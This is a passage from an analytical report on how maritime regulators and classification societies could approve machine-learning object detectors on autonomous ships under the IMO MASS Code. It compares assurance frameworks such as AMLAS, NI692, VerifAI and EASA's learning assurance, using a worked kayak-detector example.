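**Explainability.** IMO expects software to be explainable "for all decision-making processes". Read strictly, this would require a reason for each output. Explanation tools can suggest a reason, but the developer must then test it, for example by editing the nets out of a picture of a fishing boat and checking whether the label changes. The rest of the provision supports a less demanding reading, in which relevant personnel understand the technology and auditors can examine its methods and data sources. A developer can meet that by keeping good records and training those personnel. The mention of data sources is also the Code's closest reference to training data, and a surveyor could use it to ask where the pictures came from.

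**Robustness.** Software should perform consistently "in a variety of circumstances". Results counted by encounter would be better evidence of this than a proof of local robustness, if the developer reported them separately for each condition in the ODD. Such a proof would not show this, because it reveals little about performance in fog or spray, or with an unfamiliar hull. Consistency alone is worth little, because a detector that misses every kayak is consistent. The provision requires performance consistent with "intended objectives", which avoids this problem if the developer's objectives include finding kayaks.

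**Unintended bias.** IMO's provision is a single sentence that expects designers to prevent unintended bias, and IMO does not define the term. For a detector, it probably means a systematic error that puts some vessels at greater risk than others. Suppose most of the coaster's training pictures come from one of its two countries, and the detector finds 98 per cent of fishing boats there but 90 per cent in the other. With 100 independent encounters in each country, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.5 to 14.5 percentage points, so the bias is probably real but its size is uncertain. Every data set has some such differences, so a workable criterion would limit how much worse the detector may perform for any important type of vessel or place, and set a minimum performance for the worst case.

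IMO refers to eight standards and guidelines for putting the principles into practice, including IEC 61508, IACS's UR E22 and standards on software quality, navigation systems and cyber risk. None of the eight is specific to machine learning, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 is not among them. The list does not prevent an Administration from using other standards or guidelines.

Chapter 9 is more demanding than chapter 10 in one provision, which states that redundant subsystems should keep a function working after component failures, including systematic ones. A second copy of the same detector would not satisfy this, but radar that can alert the planner by itself might.

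### Technology-neutral goals and their cost

Morgan defends the goal-based approach by arguing that detailed rules written now could be obsolete before they become mandatory. The argument is strong, since a minimum score for today's camera networks might be meaningless for the sensors of 2032. Technology-neutral goals are also fair, because a hand-written radar filter that hides a kayak is as dangerous as a neural network that misses one.

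In its position paper *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships) (Revision 4)*, written before IMO adopted the Code, the classification societies' association (IACS) calls the absence of clear requirements the primary obstacle to autonomous ships. Citing a 2017 review, IACS adds that nobody can clearly define or properly carry out verification and validation without specific hardware and software requirements. The Code partly addresses this by defining terms and a procedure, but it does not supply those specific requirements. Nor does the consistency check that IACS submitted with Spain, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom in February 2026. None of the ten changes it highlights concerns how to test learned software.

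The certificate lapses when a ship moves to another country's register, and the new Administration must be "fully satisfied" before issuing its own. Suppose the first state requires the coaster's detector to find 95 per cent of all vessels, and the second requires a timely track in 95 per cent of approaches by kayaks. A detector that produces a timely track in 34 of 40 kayak approaches could pass in the first state and fail in the second without any change to the ship. Owners could also register their ships in whichever state has the easier requirement.

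Classification societies may reduce these differences, because many flag states delegate surveys to the same few societies. But a society acting for two states still has to apply the criteria each state has agreed.

IMO could set the same limit on missed vessels for every technology and still require different evidence from each. A developer of hand-written code can show which branches the tests covered, while a developer of a neural network should report where the data came from, how independent the test set was, and the results for each type of vessel. The Code does not distinguish between technologies in either the outcomes or the evidence it asks for, and this is much harder to defend for the evidence.

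### The EU AI Act and marine equipment

The EU AI Act has detailed requirements for high-risk systems, including one that training and test data be relevant and sufficiently representative, but these apply to ship equipment only indirectly. The Marine Equipment Directive covers equipment on EU-flagged ships that needs a flag state's approval under international conventions. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products covered by this directive or by certain other product laws, including those for cars and aircraft. Instead, Article 105 requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it sets technical specifications and test standards for marine equipment that uses AI as a safety component.

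The EU's start dates for high-risk systems, amended in 2026, therefore do not by themselves set a deadline for the coaster's manufacturer. The certificate periods in Article 44 do not apply directly either. New tests would become binding only once the Commission had written them into the marine rules. A camera detector that no convention requires ships to carry may also fall outside the directive, in which case those tests would not apply to it.

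### Approvals in practice

Japan's approvals are the clearest real examples, although they came before IMO adopted the Code. Genbu passed the state inspection only two days after ClassNK certified it, so much of the technical assessment was probably done beforehand. On the ferry, the state approved the software together with a crew that kept part of the look-out. This is a reasonable way to introduce an unproven system, but it does not show that the software alone is as safe as a conventional crew, or give other states a threshold for approving their own ships.

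The United States has taken a more local approach. According to The National Law Review, the Coast Guard issued a work instruction on unmanned, autonomous and remote-controlled operations on 1 June 2026. It gives risk-based guidance to district commanders, Captains of the Port and officers in charge of marine inspection, who evaluate individual operations. These officers know the local traffic but may lack the expertise to assess a neural network's test data.

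Announcements of other projects can be mistaken for approvals. CNA's *MPA, Ocean Infinity to trial autonomous and remote marine operations in Singapore* (2026) reports that Singapore's port authority and the company Ocean Infinity plan to trial autonomous and remote operations in port waters. PortNews' *HD Hyundai Samho, Avikus and ClassNK test autonomous navigation on 180K LNG* reports that ClassNK agreed in September 2026 to assess the design of a gas carrier with Avikus's navigation system. The partners are seeking "Approval in Principle" against ClassNK's own requirements. A flag state would still have to decide whether the finished ship may sail autonomously.

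### The road to a mandatory code

IMO originally aimed to complete the voluntary code in 2025 and the mandatory one in 2028, according to IACS. MarineLink gives the current timetable:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | Voluntary Code takes effect |
| December 2026 | Committee works on a framework for the experience-building phase |
| 2028 | Work on the mandatory code begins, along with amendments to SOLAS |
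| By 1 July 2030 | Expected adoption |
| 1 January 2032 | Mandatory code enters into force |

In the *experience-building phase*, governments and companies apply the voluntary Code, collect operating data and look for gaps. The committee prepared a draft framework in May, according to Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code*. It has not yet decided on the final version because it next meets from 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026).

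Countries are already preparing to influence the mandatory rules. South Korea has set up a council of 20 organisations, including shipbuilders, to identify domestic research that international standards could incorporate, according to PortNews' *South Korea launches council to shape mandatory IMO autonomous ship rules*. Shipbuilders have much of the practical experience that IMO needs, but they have an interest in tests that their own products pass.

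How much IMO learns by 2028 will depend on whether the participants record the same things. Suppose ten ships take part for a little under two years and together log 140,000 encounters without a failure. The data would support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 47,000 encounters if all ten ships ran the same unchanged software, but only about 1 in 4,700 for each system if every ship ran different software. Either estimate requires the flag states to agree on what counts as an encounter and a failure, and the ships to log the software version and every time an officer intervened. The committee could include these definitions in the framework in December, before the ships start collecting data.

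## Frameworks proposed for assuring machine learning on ships

Under the MASS Code's approval steps, the flag state and the submitter must agree on what evidence a neural network needs. Researchers, classification societies and a German government agency have proposed ways to organise that evidence. Some of these proposals use an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers usually call it a safety case if it deals only with safety. Rules for nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control already require one, according to Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*.

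### What an assurance case contains

An assurance case begins with a claim, such as "the coaster's detector finds kayaks early enough for the ship to avoid them". The developer divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test result, a calculation or a record to support it. The case also states the context in which the claim holds and the assumptions behind it. Engineers often draw the case in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard diagram format that uses different shapes for claims, evidence and assumptions.

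Such a diagram lets a surveyor challenge one link at a time. Suppose the claim that the detector finds kayaks in rain depends on 40 staged approaches with a hired kayak, and on the assumption that it looked like those on the route. A surveyor who knows that the local kayaks are grey and the hired one was orange can reject the assumption without disputing the test result.

*A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) describes the assurance case as a layer of knowledge between the real system and the decisions that rely on it. If that knowledge is wrong, an owner can make a dangerous decision even when the argument is valid.

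### A kayak detector taken through AMLAS

Paterson and colleagues, all at the University of York, developed a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages that run alongside development, each with a template for part of the argument. They illustrate it with a car's road-sign detector. For the coaster's kayak detector, the case might look like this:

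| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | A lasting track on a kayak at one nautical mile gives the ship time to avoid it | Hazard analysis, turning trials |
| 2. Requirements | A network that meets certain measurable requirements will provide that track | Camera geometry, simulation, expert review |
| 3. Data | The pictures cover kayaks throughout the ODD | Counts of encounters by condition, label audits |
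| 4. Learning | The type of network and the training method suit the task | Development log, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The network meets the requirements on data its developers never saw | Separate trials, proofs where possible |
| 6. Deployment | It still meets them on the ship's computer, and the ship notices when conditions change | Repeated tests on board, tests of the monitor |

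The first stage sets a requirement that would apply to any technology. The coaster at 12 knots and a kayak approaching at 3 knots close a one-mile gap in four minutes. If the planner takes one of those minutes to respond, a 30-degree turn clears the kayak by about 0.3 miles. The developer might therefore require a track at one mile in 95 per cent of approaches. That percentage is defensible only if radar or the officer would catch most of the other 5 per cent.

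In the second stage, the developer translates this into requirements for the network. In the coaster's case, a kayaker one metre high at one mile covers about one pixel in the 60-degree camera described earlier, and training cannot fix that. The developer has to go back and choose a longer lens, add another sensor or accept a shorter distance. AMLAS allows for returning to earlier decisions in this way, and finding the problem before anyone has collected training data is a good reason to use it.

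The translation is weaker in the road-sign example. The component must find a stop sign in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres, report a false one in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres. The developer replaces all three requirements with a mean average precision of at least 0.90. One average cannot by itself guarantee three separate limits, so Paterson and colleagues expect the developer to justify the threshold. The coaster's developer would do better to keep the limits separate. Copying the false-alarm limit would also be a mistake, because at five frames per second it would permit up to 180 false detections an hour.

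The AMLAS criteria for image data are relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. Completeness is demanding because conditions multiply. The road-sign example lists six conditions, such as fog and glare, with three or four levels each, which gives 1,728 combinations before the developer removes the impossible ones. Improving balance can conflict with safety. In the example, the developer has too few pictures of some wildlife warning signs and merges them into one class. Merging kayaks with other small boats would hide the detector's results on kayaks.

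The development log for the fourth stage records why the developer chose each design and setting. It is useful for tracing a fault later, but it would not show the difference between the two speedboat detectors described earlier. Developers also often start from a network that someone else trained, as in the road-sign example, and may know little about its training data.

Verification needs data that the development team has never used. Paterson and colleagues recommend choosing difficult cases deliberately, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. Results on hard cases do not show how often the detector will succeed at sea, so the coaster's developer also needs a set of typical approaches. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the detector succeeds in at least 95 per cent of typical approaches, the developer needs 59 independent approaches without a miss, or 93 if the plan allows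 one miss.

A tool called DeepCert combines a mathematical model of fog with the network to prove how thick the fog can become before the network's answer changes on any of the test pictures. In an illustrative graph, the road-sign detector meets its requirement up to 0.5 on the model's fog scale. The coaster's developer would have to convert such a figure into nautical miles of visibility and show that the artificial fog resembles real fog.

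At the last stage, the developer repeats the tests on the ship's computer, because converting the network for that computer can change its outputs. AMLAS also calls for monitoring in service, which can expose mistakes made at the beginning of development. When a hospital used a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, the system's developers had to revisit their hazard analysis because the system could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the diseased tissue on the accompanying map. Nobody had identified this hazard during design.

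The weakest point in the coaster's case is probably the description of the environment in the first stage. Suppose it mentions kayaks but omits paddleboards. The developer then sets no requirement for paddleboards, collects no pictures of them, and runs no tests for them. The monitor won't check for them either, since its limits come from the same description. Every claim in the table could have good evidence while the ship remained dangerous to anyone on a paddleboard. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that a complete description is particularly hard to write for open environments. Local pilots and fishermen could review the description before training starts, and the company could investigate radar echoes that had no matching detection.

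AMLAS was designed mainly for supervised learning, so the coaster's planner, which was trained by reinforcement learning, would need a different or extended method. It also assumes that a separate safety process for the whole ship has produced the right requirements for the detector.

### Documents from the manufacturer or tests by the authority

DNV's recommended practice for AI-enabled systems, DNV-RP-0671, also links claims to evidence, but is designed for projects in which several companies each hold part of the evidence. Hafver (2025) explains in *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* ("A framework for safe use and quality assurance of AI") that DNV intends each company carrying out the assurance process to produce an *assurance module*, with *assurance contracts* keeping the modules consistent with each other.

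On the coaster, the camera's manufacturer might guarantee five clear frames per second. The detector's developer could then guarantee timely tracks as long as those frames arrive, and the shipyard could rely on both guarantees. If the manufacturer later cut the frame rate to save power, the contract would show that the developer's guarantee was no longer supported. This approach suits shipping because the party that presents the evidence to the flag state often did not produce it.

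In March 2026, DNV summarised its position as four foundations: a model of the whole system, including people and surroundings; a risk assessment divided into manageable parts; arguments that link claims to evidence; and assurance that continues throughout the system's life. These principles are sensible, but they don't set a limit on how many kayaks the coaster's detector may miss. DNV also promotes the recommended practice as a practical interpretation of the EU AI Act, but this is less of an advantage for marine equipment because most of the Act does not apply to it directly.

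Bureau Veritas's NI692 specifies more concretely what a manufacturer should submit. It lists 18 documents, from the operational context and the risk assessment to the plans for monitoring and maintenance. The provider evaluates the network in eight respects, including performance, robustness and confidence, and justifies each metric and pass mark. NI692 also covers conflicts of interest. For example, if the company that supplied the data also helps to evaluate the network, an independent team should review the data.

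The numbers in NI692 are examples, not required limits. For scores calculated in service, the deployer proposes the limits, and Bureau Veritas may question or reject them. Bureau Veritas suggests it might find a maximum error rate of 0.3 too lenient.

Such limits are hard to apply during a voyage. In a sample log covering an hour of heavy rain, the system's average error rate is 0.064, below its limit of 0.08. But calculating an error rate requires labelled pictures, which the ship would not have, and NI692 does not explain how the ship would get this figure. The comparison with radar described earlier would not provide it, because it would not count a kayak that both the system and the radar had missed.

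The German proposal assigns more of the testing to the auditing authority. *VerifAI* (Stach, Koch and colleagues, September 2024) summarises a study by the Fraunhofer Center for Maritime Logistics and BSH, the German maritime agency. The paper proposes one guideline for manufacturers and another for the authority that audits them.

1. The manufacturer divides the system into components and describes each one's inputs, expected outputs, ODD and training data. It also proposes metrics and pass marks.
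2. The authority checks that these descriptions are complete and that the metrics measure what matters.
3. The authority obtains its own test data, runs the components on them and compares the results with the pass marks.
4. The authority decides which events, or how much time, should trigger another audit.

The authority has to establish whether the system works, without necessarily knowing how it works. Stach and colleagues want the EU to add this procedure to its approval rules for marine equipment as a separate "Module K".

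Fresh test data are the proposal's main strength, because the manufacturer cannot have tuned the network to them. The authority would therefore need new data whenever a manufacturer failed, retrained the network and applied again. Collecting enough real encounters each time would be expensive. One solution Stach and colleagues suggest is synthetic pictures, though these are weaker evidence than real ones. The authority would also have to adapt its tests to each product, because all 18 products in the study's market survey used ordinary colour cameras, which lack a maritime standard for exchanging data.

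If the authority tested only inputs and outputs, it could not tell the two speedboat detectors apart either, unless its pictures happened to separate hull shape from viewpoint. If it asked how the network worked, it would at least know which pictures to look for.

### Approval for recognising uncertainty

*Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships* (Murray, Rødseth and colleagues, 2022) proposes restricting learned components to a narrow task, chiefly detecting and classifying objects, and having a person in a remote control centre take over when the network is uncertain. The proposal assumes that the network will fail in some situations, so approval would depend largely on how reliably the system detects those situations and hands over in time. Murray and colleagues consider it unrealistic for a network on a certified ship to keep learning in service.

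Monte Carlo dropout is a method for measuring a network's uncertainty. The computer runs the network many times on the same picture, switching off a different random selection of its weights each time. The network is fairly certain if its confidence for a tanker stays between 0.95 and 0.98, but if its confidence for a half-hidden boat ranges from 0.3 to 0.9, the system alerts the operator. The extra runs take time, so a computer that can process five pictures a second with a single run each would need four seconds per picture for 20 runs, unless it could do several at once.

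This would help with objects that the network partly recognises, but much less with a kayak that the network classifies as water in every run, because there is no detection whose confidence could vary. Murray and colleagues rightly call for extensive testing of the system's ability to identify its own limits.

Such testing needs many failures. Suppose the detector misses a kayak in 10 of 200 approaches and the system raises an alert in nine of those ten. The alerts appear to reduce the dangerous cases from 5 per cent of approaches to 0.5 per cent, but with only ten failures, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share that triggers an alert runs from about 56 to nearly 100 per cent. The operator also has to respond in time, and the takeover studies described earlier suggest that a response can take minutes.

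### Where the detector meets the rest of the ship

NI692 excludes the integration of learned systems into larger systems, so an assessment that follows it could miss the coaster's most dangerous fault. In that fault, described earlier, the detector misses a kayak and hand-written code discards the kayak's radar echo. NI692 recommends testing compatibility with the surrounding system, but a detector can exchange data correctly with software that discards the wrong echoes. NI692 also excludes language models, AI based on hand-written rules, and cybersecurity, for which Bureau Veritas has separate rules.

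A manufacturer who follows NI692 therefore needs another method for the ship as a whole. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) describes two possible methods. DNV's class rules for autonomous and remotely operated ships cover navigation, engineering, operations and safety, and aim to make these ships at least as safe as conventional vessels. The European Maritime Safety Agency commissioned RBAT, a 19-step risk assessment method.

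RBAT does not require engineers to estimate how often software will fail, which nobody can do reliably for a new neural network. It rates each scenario by its worst outcome, how well the safeguards would work, and how often the ship is exposed to the conditions that make the scenario possible. For the missed kayak, the worst outcome is a death and the intended safeguard is radar. An engineer who examined how the radar data reach the planner would probably discover that the safeguard does not work. But RBAT leaves out the failure rate, so engineers would still need the detector's own test results to show that the rate is low.

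### Aviation's learning assurance

The nearest developed comparison is in aviation, where the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its process *learning assurance*. Bureau Veritas lists EASA's 2023 AI roadmap among its references. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements leading down to code on the left and tests leading back up on the right. EASA's 2024 guidance uses a W, with extra strokes for preparing the data, training the network and verifying the result. The developer then converts the network for the aircraft's computer and verifies it again.

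EASA also expects the developer to define the operating conditions of the machine-learning component separately from those of the whole aircraft, and to justify its claims about how well the network will perform on unseen data. Mathematical bounds on that performance are often too loose to be useful for large networks, so developers still depend heavily on representative tests.

The process would need to be adapted for shipping. EASA certifies aircraft designs for the whole European Union, so one authority can learn from experience what evidence is adequate. Shipping has many flag states, and each has to judge evidence it may rarely see.

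### The frameworks compared

A dash in the table below means that the answer is unclear from the published descriptions discussed here. The DNV column is based on DNV's own summaries of its practice.

| Question | AMLAS | DNV-RP-0671 | NI692 | VerifAI | ESREL 2022 proposal (Murray) | EASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which learned faults does it address? | Those from requirements, data, training and conversion | Unknowns in AI, as a source of risk | Those from data, labels, training and rewards | Any that appear in the audit's results | Errors on unfamiliar inputs | Those from data, training and conversion |
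| How does it specify the task? | Performance and robustness requirements | Claims based on stakeholders' interests | Operational context and list of functions | Expected outputs for each component | Narrow task with limits for handover | Requirements and operating conditions for the learned part |
| What does it ask of the data? | Relevance, accuracy, balance, completeness | Separate DNV practice | Ten aspects of quality | Description by manufacturer, fresh data from authority | Lists problems, no criteria | Complete, representative, separate sets |
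| How does it cover scenarios? | Conditions and ranges chosen with experts | – | Tests in expected and unexpected conditions | Depends on authority's data | Extensive testing | Coverage of operating conditions |
| Who sets numerical pass marks? | Developer, with reasons | – | Provider and deployer; society may reject limits for service | Manufacturer proposes, authority checks | – | Developer proposes |
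| Does it cover integration? | Final stage, plus separate work on whole system | Model of whole system | Excluded, apart from compatibility tests | By component | Handover to operator | Second verification, then system tests |
| What does it monitor? | Performance and assumptions | System, evidence and risks | Inputs, outputs, drift and misuse | Events that call for a new audit | Network's uncertainty | Operating limits and performance |
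| What follows retraining? | Repeat affected stages | Update evidence | Repeat life cycle; new approval if operational context changes | Audit changed components | – | Approval as a design change |
| Who checks the evidence? | – | – | Bureau Veritas | Auditing authority | Approval authority | EASA |

None of these frameworks gives a general pass mark for a ship's detector, which is reasonable because the acceptable miss rate depends on the ship's speed, its other sensors and the local traffic. But a manufacturer that follows any of them carefully still has to negotiate that rate, which is the most important number.

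The frameworks differ on retraining more than the short entries suggest. Under NI692, every update should repeat the whole life cycle, including evaluation, but the note expressly requires a new approval only if the update affects the operational context. The coaster's developer could retrain the detector to improve it at night, leave the stated operating conditions unchanged, and argue that the existing approval still applies, even though the new version might miss more kayaks by day.

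VerifAI would let the authority audit only the changed component, which saves work but could miss effects on other components. If retraining lowered the detector's confidence scores overall, a planner with fixed confidence limits could start to ignore vessels that it used to avoid. The authority would therefore also have to retest the components that use the detector's output.

### Trials so far

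AMLAS has the most published applications. Paterson and colleagues cite a study, led by AMLAS co-developer Hawkins, that applied the full method to a wildfire alert system. The resulting safety case covers two main hazards, missed fires and false alarms. Researchers also applied AMLAS to a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. The hardest part was defining an unsafe recommendation, which required doctors, software developers and safety engineers to work together.

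The most useful outside evidence comes from Borg and colleagues, who applied AMLAS to a car's automatic emergency braking system for pedestrians. They found AMLAS a systematic way to repeat and refine the work, and stressed the operating context and the need for further evaluation in simulation. Paterson and colleagues single out this study as an independent assessment.

These trials show that teams can use AMLAS to build a coherent case, but not that the finished components are safer. A study could test this by giving two teams the same detector to develop, with only one team using AMLAS, and comparing how many kayaks the two detectors miss on a third party's test data. Paterson and colleagues list some basic questions as still open, including how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify data requirements.

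The closest maritime trial concerns naval cameras. *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026), presented in April 2026, describes work by the defence company Thales UK. The framework adapts AMLAS and sets stricter requirements as human supervision decreases. It includes health monitoring, fault-tolerant operation, and hazard analysis covering both malfunctions and use in unsuitable surroundings. The published outline gives no results, so it does not show whether AMLAS helped Thales find faults.

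VerifAI and the ESREL 2022 proposal are concepts, and neither publication reports a trial. Hafver states that trustworthy and responsible AI can be achieved by following DNV-RP-0671, but offers no comparison to support this. DNV sells assurance services, and its call for continuous assurance would create continuing work for companies like DNV, though changing traffic is a good independent reason for the recommendation. Bureau Veritas has a similar commercial interest in NI692, and the equipment maker Kongsberg Seatex contributed to the ESREL 2022 paper. The York researchers have a professional interest in AMLAS, so the study by Borg and colleagues is more valuable than its modest conclusions suggest.

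### Can an audit of the process show that a detector is safe?

Most of these frameworks can reasonably be criticised for checking how a company worked rather than whether its detector works. A manufacturer could submit all 18 documents in NI692, with a trained team, careful labels and complete logs, and still have a detector that misses four kayaks in ten. If nobody had asked for results on kayaks, the documents might not show this. DNV itself warns machine-learning teams that reproducible training, automated release and monitoring are not enough where failures have serious consequences.

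The usual reply is that no single test could show that the detector is safe either, because there are too many possible scenes and some failures are rare. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, holds that every system carries some risk, so assurance should show whether the remaining risks are acceptable. It adds that assurance stays valid only if the owner keeps re-examining the system. On this view, records of the process help explain why a good test result is likely to hold in untested conditions.

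The reply is correct about single tests, but many pieces of evidence do not necessarily add up to a strong case. Suppose a developer makes five checks, each with an 80 per cent chance of revealing any given fault. If the checks are independent, only about one fault in 3,000 escapes all five. But if all five depend on the same description of the environment, and one fault in 20 involves something missing from that description, such as the paddleboard, then at least one fault in 20 escapes, however carefully the developer carries out the checks.

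To judge an assurance case, a surveyor should ask what test result would have forced the developer to withdraw each important claim. If the answer is more than one miss in 93 typical kayak approaches, the claim is about the detector's performance. If the argument would read the same whether the detector found every kayak or missed four in ten, it describes the company's working methods, and the surveyor should ask for the kayak results before approving anything.
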